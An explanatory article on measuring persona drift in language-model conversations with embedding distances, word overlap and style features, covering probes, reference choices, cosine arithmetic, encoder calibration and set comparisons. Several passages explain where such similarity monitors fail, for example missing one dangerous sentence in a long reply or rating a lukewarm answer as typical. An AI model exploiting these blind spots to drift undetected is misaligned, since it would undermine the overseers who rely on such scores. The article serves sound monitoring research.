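# Measuring persona drift by text similarity: embeddings, word overlap and style features

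## How a text-similarity drift score is built

A language model's persona is the character, role, values and manner it should keep up. Persona drift is the model's departure from that persona over the course of a conversation. A developer usually assigns the persona in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. It may describe a patient maths tutor or a brisk travel agent. Companies also train a default persona into the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This is the helpful assistant that answers when nobody has asked for a different persona.

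Researchers differ slightly on what counts as a persona. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "a specified configuration of characteristics, behavior, and goals" that a model is instructed to embody, which excludes the model's trained default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mainly refers to that default when it describes persona drift as a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified.

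Comparing texts is a way to measure drift that takes little compute. A drift score is the computed distance between something the model wrote late in the conversation and a reference text that shows the persona intact. Developers can use drift measurements to compare remedies or to trigger them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared several ways of reminding a model of its persona in simulated conversations. Repeating the full persona, or adding a reflective reminder, slowed drift by 22 to 38 per cent. An instruction about specific behaviours, given only when the model's measured drift crossed a threshold, slowed it by 87 per cent. When a drift score triggers the remedy, it matters which changes in the text raise the score.

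Suppose a system prompt describes Ines, a bicycle mechanic who speaks in short, gruff sentences and won't let a customer ride an unsafe bike. Early in the conversation, a customer asks about squealing brakes and the model answers, "Pads are gone. Don't ride it till I've changed them." Thirty turns later the customer asks again. If the model now answers, "Great question! Your brake pads have worn out, so I'd kindly recommend leaving the bike at home until we can replace them," the advice is the same but the gruff voice is gone. If it instead answers, "Pads are gone. Ride it till I've changed them," it keeps the voice and nine of the ten words, but the advice could kill someone. Both answers are persona drift, but a count of shared words would rate the polite answer as very different from the original and the dangerous one as nearly identical.

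### Eight rounds of self-chat

The customer in that story asked the same question twice, but in real conversations the questions change. Answers to different questions will differ whether or not the persona has drifted. Researchers therefore often use a probe, a fixed question they ask the model at several points so that they can compare the answers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an influential early version in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds, with one copy playing the user and the other the agent under test. Then, at each round of the transcript, they replaced the simulated user's message with the probe and had the agent answer again. If the agent's system prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe might be a question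 about what to do in London as a tourist.

The team wrote 100 system prompts and averaged results across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, gradually stopped following its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its adherence still fell by about 10 per cent. The first version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, called this persona drift. The later text calls it instruction drift, which is more accurate because many of the prompts concern things like answer format or reply language.

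Li and colleagues scored answers with a separate short Python function for each system prompt. They did not use a text distance, although later distance scores derive from their protocol. Each function returned a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for better compliance. For the French prompt, the function used a language-detection library to return the probability that the reply was in French. For a prompt demanding joy, it returned a sentiment score. This scoring needed no human readers or calls to a proprietary model.

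Such a function measures one property chosen beforehand, so its result is easy to interpret. It can also show what the model is drifting toward. When Li and colleagues swapped in the other chatbot's probe and function, they found that the agent was slowly taking on its partner's instruction. A distance from the agent's original answers would also have risen, but it would not have shown the direction of the change. The weakness of these functions is that they are narrow. It is easy to write a few lines of code that detect French, but much harder to write ones that detect gruffness, let alone a refusal to let people ride with worn brakes.

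### From two texts to one number

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) kept the probes and replaced the functions with a distance. SPASM generates conversations between a simulated client, who has a persona, and a second model that responds. Its drift score has every part that a text-similarity score needs.

The score compares the client's later answers to three probes with a reference set, which is the client's answers to the same probes before the conversation begins. One probe is "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?", another asks how the client copes with stress or uncertainty, and the last is "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" Other scores use other references, such as human-written samples or the model's own previous turn.

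The next step is to turn both texts into numbers. Luo and Laban use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding (384 numbers in the encoder that Ko and Geiping used). Encoders are trained to give similar embeddings to texts that people use in similar ways. A score can also skip the encoder and count shared words, or measure features of style such as comma use and sentence length. The distance between the two sets of numbers is the drift for that probe at that turn.

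Last comes a summary. With n answers to compare at turn t, the general form is

drift(t) = (1/n) × [ d(f(x₁), f(r₁)) + … + d(f(xₙ), f(rₙ)) ]

where x is a later answer, r its reference, f the step that turns text into numbers, and d the distance. Luo and Laban average over personas and conversations, plot the result turn by turn, and also compute the area under the curve to get one figure for the whole conversation. The area is handy for comparing systems but it throws away the shape. A model that strays badly for two turns and recovers can have the same area as one that slips a little and never comes back.

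Averaging over probes can also hide differences between them, and Luo and Laban report their three separately. They tested labelling every line of the dialogue history that each model receives as its own or its partner's, using 50 personas with three conversations each. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played both parts, the labelling lowered drift on the questions about values and stress by 0.036 and 0.031, respectively. The drop on motivation was 0.006, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.46). Averaging the three would have suggested a moderate improvement on all of them.

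This method relies on a doubtful assumption, which Luo and Laban state explicitly, that embeddings barely change when a text is paraphrased. If that were true, a larger distance would mean a change of substance. But *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in software agents, concluded that similarity scores track wording far more strongly than meaning.

### Cosine distance

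The usual distance between embeddings depends on the angle between them. Think of each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The cosine similarity of two arrows u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the first number of u times the first number of v, plus the second times the second, and so on. The denominator is the product of the lengths of u and v as arrows (not the lengths of the texts), and dividing by it means that only the arrows' directions affect the cosine. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so it runs from 0 to 2.

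If a toy encoder represents each answer with only two numbers, the reference answer might get (0.8, 0.6) and a later answer (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Both vectors have length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the cosine similarity is also 0.96 and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The angle between them is about 16 degrees.

For arrows of length one, cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their tips. In the toy case, the tips differ by 0.2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and half of that is 0.04, matching the earlier result. This holds in general because ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v), which for length-one arrows is 2 − 2cos(u, v).

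Because this distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, adding up the distances between neighbouring turns does not give the distance from the start. Suppose a model's answers turn by 16 degrees between the first probe and the second, and by another 16 degrees in the same direction before the third. Each step has a distance of 0.04, but the third answer is about 0.15 from the first, rather than the 0.08 you get by adding the two steps.

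The formula doesn't show whether a drift score of 0.04 is large. That figure is about the size of the effects that Luo and Laban report. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both parts, their change to the dialogue history lowered drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the probe. Whether such a figure matters depends partly on the noise floor, which is the distance between repeated answers to the same question when nothing has changed. Luo and Laban limit this noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero.

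### Probes and ordinary turns

A probe can disturb what it measures, since a question about the persona's values may act as a reminder of the persona. Luo and Laban avoid this by probing in a separate call. A copy of the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far, then answers the probe, and its answer never enters the main conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students, did the same with a questionnaire, using snapshots of the dialogue taken after the third, sixth and ninth turns.

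The alternative is to compare the model's ordinary turns in the conversation. This needs no extra questions, works on stored logs, and uses the words that users read. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) applied cosine distance and two word-based distances to the turns of two models in conversation. Ko and Geiping followed 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics by embedding each response. But ordinary turns answer different questions, so the distance between them also reflects changes of subject. Ko and Geiping partly corrected for this by subtracting the average embedding for each debate topic from the embeddings of its responses.

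The choice between the two matters because they can produce opposite results. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave seven models personas with different degrees of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. At three points the models filled in a symptom questionnaire about themselves, while three of the seven also acted as observers, rating what each model had said in the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 36, the strongest personas' self-reports rose by 0.2 between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. The models kept describing the persona accurately but acted it out less as the conversation went on.

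Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found the reverse. The study began with an always-on agent called Paul, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A software quirk put Paul's persona in the system prompt when a session started but not when it resumed. In one experiment on resumed sessions, all ten agents handled an ordinary message without any visible break in identity, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were. Neither study used a text-distance score, but such a score would have to be computed on either questionnaire answers or ordinary turns. On questionnaire answers it would probably have missed the fading that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues saw, and on ordinary turns it might well have missed the loss of Paul.

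### Why developers use distances

The other methods cost more or need more access. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) is a good example of the second problem. *The Assistant Axis* tracks drift through a model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while producing text, and this works for open models such as Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The public cannot see the activations of closed models. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, gives this as the reason for building a drift detector on cosine similarity alone. (The paper comes from the company behind the tool, and the tool scores the user's prompts rather than the model's replies, so its results say little about drift in what a model writes.)

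A judge model, which reads the text and grades it, needs no such access, but the computation required grows quickly. One measure in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a judge compare each response with every earlier one, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 responses. With embeddings, the encoder processes only the 20 texts, and the distances are then calculated with simple arithmetic. A fixed encoder also gives the same two texts essentially the same distance every time, whereas judges disagree with one another. In the ADHD study, agreement among the three rating models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

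*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, combines judge-scored probes with a mechanical check much like those of Li and colleagues. The model must output a single command with no preamble, and a program checks whether it did.

Unlike the function for the French prompt, which responds to French, a cosine distance does not measure a named property. It responds to anything that moves the embedding, so anyone using it has to work out which change in the text moved the number. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on embeddings as measures in social science, makes it the core requirement that variation in the score come from the thing of interest and not from topic, style or length. If Ines's later answer lies 0.04 from her first, she may have turned polite, stopped caring about safety, written three times as much, or moved on to a different bike.

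## What later responses are compared with

A distance of 0.04 means little unless you know which text the response was compared with. Comparing it with Ines's persona description helps show whether the model is doing what the developer asked, while comparing it with her first answer helps show whether the model has changed since the conversation began. A model that got Ines wrong from the start and never changed would do perfectly on the second comparison despite doing badly on the first.

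### The persona description and written examples

The persona description is the obvious reference because it states what the developer wanted, but a response can fit the persona and still be far from the description, since the two are different kinds of text. Suppose the description is "Ines is a mechanic who speaks in short, gruff sentences" and the model, playing Ines perfectly, says of a bike, "Pads are gone." An encoder would probably place the two far apart because they differ in both style and subject. It might place "As a gruff mechanic, I speak in short sentences" much closer to the description, although Ines would never say that.

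Wang ran into this mismatch while building Nautilus Compass, the tool that scores users' prompts rather than the model's replies. It compares each prompt with short texts, which Wang calls anchors, that describe either good working habits or known mistakes. The score is the prompt's similarity to the good anchors minus its similarity to the bad ones. At first the anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". On 100 invented prompts, half good and half bad, the score had an AUROC of 0.51. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random good prompt above a random bad one, so 0.51 is about as good as guessing.

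Wang then rewrote the anchors as first-person sentences about concrete tasks, such as "I hardcode the API key into the file because the project is small". AUROC rose to 0.79. Wang credits the grammar, which now matched that of the prompts, but the new anchors also name specific actions that the maxims left out, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations. (The paper's best figure, 0.92, came after Wang added anchors modelled on prompts from the same test set that the tool had got wrong. The abstract reports 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, yet the body of the paper says that those results are still to follow.)

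A developer can avoid the mismatch by writing out the answers that Ines ought to give to each probe. A large distance then means that the model doesn't answer like the examples, which could be because it has drifted or because it and the developer have different ways of being gruff. In the second case the distance is large from the first turn and stays about the same, so changes in the distance matter as well as its size. Written examples are still valuable because, like the description, they can reveal a model that was out of character from the start.

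Another solution is to keep the description and replace the distance with a judge. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* does this with a measure called prompt-to-line consistency:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × [ J(P, r₁) + … + J(P, r_T) ]

P is the persona prompt, and r₁ to r_T are the model's responses. J is 1 if a judge model finds a response consistent with the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Here a higher number means less drift. The judge can recognise "Pads are gone" as gruff even though the remark doesn't resemble the description.

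The judge can also miss contradictions, because it reads each response without the rest of the conversation. One persona in the study, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first line, Ethan said that he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. The judge marked that line as a contradiction, along with his next one, about rescuing a hiker from a cliff. Ethan then explained how a mentor had brought him into the rescue organisation. The judge marked this line as consistent, since on its own it suited a man who cared about conservation. Ethan scored 0.6, with three of his five lines counted as consistent.

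Comparing responses with a fixed description can also make a justified change look like drift. The study simulated therapy patients, and models often had them recover implausibly fast. But a patient who improves a little over a long conversation may be realistic, and the team acknowledges that its measures could penalise this. Measuring each response's distance from the description would have the same problem.

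### The model's own earlier answers

When later responses are compared with something the model wrote earlier, the two texts are at least of the same kind, but any early mistake becomes part of the standard. For example, Ethan's cliff rescue contradicts his persona but fits very well with his first line.

The same study's second measure, line-to-line consistency, shows how much this matters:

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × [ m₂ + … + m_T ]

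where m_t is the smallest of J(r₁, r_t), …, J(r_{t−1}, r_t). A response therefore gets 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier response. For 20 responses the team needed 19 calls to the judge rather than 190, because each time the judge read the whole history and listed the lines that conflicted with the new one. It did not see the persona. In open-ended conversations, Llama-8B scored 0.992 on this measure and 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, while more than a third of its lines contradicted its persona.

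Measuring distance from the first turn would miss Ethan's mistake for the same reason. First turns are also often atypical, since people tend to open with greetings and questions about what the other person wants. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset about changes of tone in conversation, labels every first turn as free of drift because it sets the context, but labels 74.8 per cent of second turns and 52.8 per cent of third turns as drift. The first turn is probably a poor guide to the tone of the rest, since it's hard to believe that three quarters of conversations lose their proper tone after one exchange.

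A model sometimes starts a conversation out of character and returns to its default persona later. *The Assistant Axis*, which tracks the default persona through activations, found that philosophy and therapy conversations sometimes started at some distance from it. Writing conversations occasionally did too, but later moved back toward it. A drift score that used the first turn as its reference would rise as the model returned to its default persona.

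Researchers can partly correct for different starting points by subtracting each conversation's first score from its later ones. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* repeated its analysis this way, and all five kinds of reminder still slowed drift compared with no reminder. The correction makes conversations comparable with one another, but it doesn't help if they all begin out of character.

Luo and Laban avoid the untypical first turn by taking their reference answers before the conversation starts. A large distance means the model answers the same question differently than it did with only its instructions as context. This is a good definition of change, but it assumes that the reference answers fit the persona.

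### The previous turn

A score can instead measure the distance between each answer and the one before it, or an average of the last few. Neighbouring turns tend to be about the same thing, so this moving baseline keeps the subjects of the two texts fairly close. A large distance means something changed abruptly.

When change is gradual, the distance between neighbouring answers can stay small while the distance from the first answer grows large. Suppose the embedding of a model's answers turns by 3 degrees at every step, always in the same direction. The cosine distance between neighbours is 1 − cos 3°, or about 0.0014. After 20 steps the embedding has turned by 60 degrees, and the distance from the first answer is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5.

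| Steps since the first answer | Distance from previous answer | Distance from average of previous five | Distance from first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.012 | 0.134 |
| 20 | 0.0014 | 0.012 | 0.500 |

Suppose each answer's embedding turns 3 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction. The average of the previous five answers then points in the direction of the middle one, which is three answers back. The angle between the current answer and that average is therefore always 9 degrees, and the cosine distance is always 0.012, however long the conversation lasts. A longer window gives a larger distance, but that distance also stays constant because the average shifts along with the answers.

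As with the 16-degree turns earlier, adding up the distances between neighbouring responses gives a total far smaller than the distance from the start. The total also can't distinguish steady drift from random movement. If every 3-degree step went in a random direction, the cosine with the first answer would shrink on average by a factor of cos 3° per step. After 20 steps it would be (cos 3°)²⁰, or about 0.973, which leaves the model only 0.027 from where it started, while steady drift with steps of the same size would take it much further.

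In practice, a step of 0.0014 would probably also disappear below the noise floor.

Moving baselines also have trouble with abrupt changes if the change lasts. If Ines turns polite at turn 12 and stays polite, the distance from the previous turn jumps once, then returns to normal at turn 13, even though she no longer sounds like a gruff mechanic. Something similar happened to Deborah, another persona in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Deborah lives in West Virginia, but midway through a conversation she copied her partner's sentence about finding solace in the parks around Duluth. Her last two lines were identical, so any text distance between them would be zero, but the judge marked both as contradicting her persona.

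A moving baseline is therefore best used as an alarm for sudden breaks, alongside a reference that stays put.

### Answers after a control conversation

Answers collected before the conversation provide a fixed reference, but they follow almost no text, while later answers follow a great deal. The length of the input alone might change a model's answers. *ContextEcho* tests for this by giving the same model a long, meaningless conversation.

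The benchmark uses recordings of real coding sessions, in which a model works on someone's software for hours. At a chosen point, the researchers copy the conversation so far and add a sentence telling the model to set the coding aside. They then ask a probe question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", save the answer and discard the copy. As in Luo and Laban's study, the probe stays out of the main conversation, so the researchers can test the same session at a dozen points.

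They then ask the same probe after filler. This is meaningless text in the style of "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. A judge rates every answer from 0 to 3 for how well it keeps the manner of a trained assistant, which would normally say that it has no favourite language. The drift gap is

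gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

A positive gap means the real session moved the model further from its usual manner than the filler did. *ContextEcho* uses a judge here and, separately, six countable style features. A distance score could use the same design, with the answers after filler as its reference set.

The choice of control changes the result a lot. The gap was 0.684 points when measured against answers from an empty chat, but only 0.200 when measured against answers given after nonsense filler. On these figures, about 70 per cent of the apparent change also occurred when the model had read only filler, and a score based on pre-conversation answers would have counted all of that as drift.

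The researchers also shuffled the real session in one test and replaced it with a real session from unrelated work in another. Ratings after these substitutes differed from those after the original by 0.018 and 0.013 points, both too small to distinguish from zero. The drift therefore probably didn't depend on the particular course of events, such as a model growing familiar with one user over hours of debugging, and real working sessions in general seem to produce it.

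It is unclear what causes the gap between real sessions and filler. Real sessions have a subject, a task and a user with a personality, all of which filler lacks, and any of these could account for the gap. General confusion is a poor explanation, because the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models on plain factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

The average gap also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, it was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but five different judges gave averages from −0.116 to 0.166. Differences between models were more robust than the overall level. For example, all the judges agreed that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 drifted more than its Opus 4.8. The main comparison of 23 models is also limited because it used a single session recorded with Claude. Most of the models were continuing a transcript that another model had written, and they might drift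 differently in a conversation of their own.

The control also shows when early turns are safe to use as a reference, which can differ between a model and its successor. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after one step of the session and 0.72 after 500, so comparing later answers with the earliest ones would have revealed almost none of it. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only 0.04 after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25, so the first few turns would have made a reasonable baseline.

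### One reference answer or several

Luo and Laban compare later answers with a single baseline answer per probe. Setting the temperature to zero makes that baseline repeatable but not necessarily typical. Asked about her brakes, Ines could say "Pads are gone" or "Not safe. Leave it with me." Both are in character, but if the baseline is the first, the second will look like drift. This error won't average out over the conversation, because every later answer is compared with the same baseline.

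A simple calculation shows the benefit of having more. Treat the embeddings of in-character answers as points scattered around a centre, and call their average squared distance from it σ². If nothing has changed, the average squared distance between a new answer and the mean of k independent reference answers is

σ² × (1 + 1/k)

With one reference answer this is 2σ², and with five it is 1.2σ². It can't fall below σ², because the new answer varies as well. So the first five answers bring most of the improvement, and collecting fifty would add little.

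*ContextEcho* shows how too few answers can mislead, though its example involves judge ratings rather than distances. With one answer to each of five probes, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00, as if the coding session had made it more like an assistant. When the researchers collected 25 answers per probe, the gap became +0.44. Chance wasn't the only cause of the change, since the company serving the model had returned some empty answers the first time. For Haiku 4.5, an initial gap of 0.60 after one step of the session fell to 0.24 when the researchers asked each probe in five different wordings, and 0.24 was too small to rule out chance.

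A developer with several reference answers has to decide how to combine them. One option is to average their embeddings, or to average over many ordinary responses, as some measures of writing style do. A large distance from this average then means that a response is unusual for this model in this role. But if the average includes responses from late in the conversation, the reference will contain some of the drift.

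The average of a persona's answers can also match a reply that the persona would never give. Suppose that Ines is harsh about dangerous brakes and tender about old steel frames, and that the embeddings of two such answers are 60 degrees apart. A lukewarm reply whose embedding lies halfway between them has a cosine distance of 0.134 from each answer but 0 from their average, so it would count as more typical of Ines than either of her real answers.

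Another method is to keep the references separate and measure the distance to the closest few, rather than to their average. Wang switched to the three closest references because averaging 25 varied ones seemed likely to blur them together. The change raised AUROC by less than 0.001, but the tool could now show which references a prompt had matched, so users could see what had triggered an alert.

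## Distance between sentence embeddings

The distance between two texts' embeddings depends on the encoder as well as the texts, because the encoder's design and training determine which differences between the texts affect the distance.

### From tokens to one vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Its layers then adjust every vector according to the other tokens in the text. By the last layer, "pads" has a different vector in "Pads are gone" than in a sentence about water lilies. Researchers call these adjusted vectors contextual.

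The text now has one vector per token, but a drift score needs a single vector for the whole text. Pooling produces it, often by taking the average:

e = (h₁ + … + h_m) / m

where h₁ to h_m are the contextual vectors of the m tokens. Some encoders keep one token's vector instead. The encoder bge-base uses a marker that it adds at the start of the text. Encoders built from the language models behind chatbots often use the last token, because in those models a token's vector reflects only the text up to that point.

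Pooling the vectors of an ordinary language model tends to give a poor measure of similarity, so developers train sentence encoders further. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases, and adjust the encoder until partners get similar vectors and other texts get different ones. For a text a with partner p and unrelated texts n₁ to n_k, this contrastive training typically minimises

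loss = −log( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / [exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + exp(cos(a, n₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(a, n_k)/τ)] )

The loss is small when the partner's cosine is well above all the others. The temperature τ sets how large the gap has to be. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, reports a temperature of 0.01 for E5, a widely used family of encoders. At that temperature, if the partner's cosine is only 0.05 higher than an unrelated text's, the partner counts e⁵ (about 148) times as much in the formula. If that is the only unrelated text, the loss is below 0.01, so further training barely pushes the text away. An encoder can therefore separate related from unrelated texts very well while giving both a high cosine.

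The training pairs determine what the encoder treats as similar. A pair like "Pads are gone" and "Your brake pads have worn out" would teach it to place the gruff and polite versions of a remark close together. That is useful for a search engine, but measuring Ines's drift requires the two to be far apart.

### One bad sentence in a long response

Averaging dilutes local changes. Suppose that every sentence in a reference answer has the same vector, and that the later answer differs in one sentence, whose vector is at right angles to the rest. If each answer has n sentences of equal length, the cosine between their averages is

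(n − 1) / √((n − 1)² + 1)

The change produces a cosine distance of 0.29 in a two-sentence answer, 0.006 in a ten-sentence answer and 0.0014 in a twenty-sentence answer. If Ines gave ten sentences of sound advice on brake maintenance and then, late in the conversation, replaced one of them with "Ride it till I've changed them", her score might hardly change. Real encoders won't match these figures exactly, because a new sentence also alters the contextual vectors of its neighbours and the vectors of ordinary sentences don't all point the same way. But mean pooling still gives each token only a small share of the result.

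One remedy is to embed each sentence separately. Tacheny does this for texts of several sentences, then combines the vectors in a weighted average that gives more weight to sentences close to the overall mean. A sentence whose cosine with the mean is 0.9 gets about one and a half times the weight of a sentence at 0.5. This suits a measure of the text's general topic, but a drift score built this way would give less weight to a sentence that was out of character. Using the largest sentence distance as the score would keep that sentence's effect. However, the largest distance also rises by chance as responses get longer, so the responses compared would need to be of similar length.

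Long responses can also exceed the encoder's input limit. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 accepts 256 tokens by default, roughly 200 English words, and the usual software drops the rest without an error. If two answers share their first 256 tokens, their distance is zero no matter how they end. The measure can therefore miss persona drift, because a model that slips back into its default persona may show it in the last line, with an offer to help with anything else.

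### The same cosine from different encoders

Real embeddings are spread unevenly across directions. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that the vectors of early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated items have a high cosine. If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly, the cosine of two unrelated texts would usually be near 0, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions (0.05 for 384 dimensions).

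In an extreme case reported in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), two random sentences encoded with GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The average cosine distance between random sentences was therefore 0.004, and a drift score of 0.04 would be ten times as large.

GPT-2 would be an unusual choice for a drift score today, but encoders trained to compare sentences also differ widely. Tacheny ran six of them on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 scale.

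| Encoder | Share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 0.63 |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.19 to 0.21 |

People rated only 24.5 per cent of the pairs 0.8 or higher. Two sentences at a cosine distance of 0.2 are thus fairly similar if the distance is measured with all-mpnet, but barely related if it is measured with gte-base. A developer who sets an alarm at a certain drift score needs a new threshold after changing the encoder.

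The order of the pairs was much more stable. Each encoder's ranking correlated with the human ranking at between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Tacheny compared sentence pairs two at a time, any two encoders disagreed about which pair was more similar in 8 to 15 per cent of cases. A finding that one model drifts much more than another would therefore probably hold with a different encoder, but a finding of a narrow difference might not.

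An encoder with a high baseline cosine can still rank pairs well. Of the six encoders, e5-base had the highest correlation with human judgement, even though it gave most pairs a cosine of at least 0.8. Rankings get worse when a few dimensions contain most of the variance, because those dimensions dominate the dot product. In GPT-2, one of the 768 dimensions contains 41 per cent of the variance.

Parupudi compared nineteen ways of measuring similarity on nineteen encoders. In the nine encoders where a single dimension held more than 1 per cent of the variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. In the other ten, the best alternative improved it by 0.001. One successful alternative compared the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings, which limits the effect of a very large value. Removing the ten strongest directions from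 the first group's embeddings raised cosine's correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, whereas removing ten random directions made little difference. An encoder's type of training does not reliably predict its group, since E5-Mistral was in the first group despite contrastive training and multilingual BERT, a plain language model, was in the second. The tests used short, mostly English texts, so it is unclear how well these findings hold for long responses.

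There are two ways to put encoders on a common scale. One, used by Tacheny, is to fit an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosine into the average human rating. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also considered very similar ranged from 29 to 73 per cent across encoders before the conversion and from 79 to 86 per cent after it. On two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, the converted values no longer matched human ratings, though they still agreed fairly well across encoders. For a drift score, the bigger limitation is that raters judged how similar two sentences were, not whether the same character might have said both.

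*When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) standardises distances without human ratings by subtracting the average distance in a collection of responses and dividing by the standard deviation. The resulting z-score shows which distances are unusual for that encoder and collection. But some distances will be above average even if the persona never changed.

### A quiz about the persona

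A score can be hard to interpret even when its encoder is known. One example is identity recall, a measure from *ID-RAG* by Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025). The team simulated a mayoral election in a fictional town. At each of seven steps, the two candidates, Alice and Bob, answered 20 questions about their own professions, values and politics. The score is the average cosine similarity between their answers and a written answer key, computed with all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings, so higher is better.

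Agents that had to infer their identity from a growing store of memories scored about 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With the two GPT models, scores fell as the simulation went on. Platnick and colleagues then gave the agents a separate file of facts about their identity. With GPT-4o mini, this raised Alice's score at the last step from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60.

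The agents could consult that file during the quiz, so part of the gain may come from looking up answers. The absolute scores are also ambiguous, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were wrong, or that all of them were right but phrased differently from the answer key. Of the six encoders Tacheny tested, all-mpnet gave raw values closest to human ratings, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because an agent's chatty reply and a terse entry in an answer key are less alike in form than the sentence pairs in that test.

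### Comparing sets of answers

A developer might collect twenty answers before a conversation (set A) and twenty late in it (set B), then scale every embedding to length one. The simplest comparison is the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, 1 − cos(ā, b̄). Another is the mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over every pair of one answer from A and one from B.

A third option, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity between the sets with the similarity inside them:

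MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are different answers from A, b and b′ are different answers from B, and k is a similarity function. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If A and B come from the same source, the three terms cancel on average.

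In the earlier example, Ines is harsh about dangerous brakes and tender about old steel frames. Here we assume that half her reference answers are of each kind and that the embeddings of the two kinds are 60 degrees apart. The table gives the distances for large sets, with γ = 0.5.

| Later answers | Distance between averages | Mean pairwise distance | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harsh, half tender, as before | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
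| All harsh | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| All lukewarm, halfway between the two | 0 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The distance between averages again fails to detect the lukewarm Ines. Mean pairwise distance does worse, because it is the same for the all-harsh Ines as for the unchanged one and falls when she turns lukewarm. For embeddings of length one, it equals 1 minus the dot product of the two averages, and the average of a more scattered set is a shorter vector. The measure therefore mixes the distance between the sets with the variety inside them. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* uses the mean over all pairs within a single set of responses to paraphrased prompts, where the aim is to measure variety.

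Published descriptions are sometimes unclear about which distance was calculated. In Luo and Laban's analysis of whole conversations, the note under the table defines one measure as an average pairwise distance, but the appendix defines it as a distance from the persona's average.

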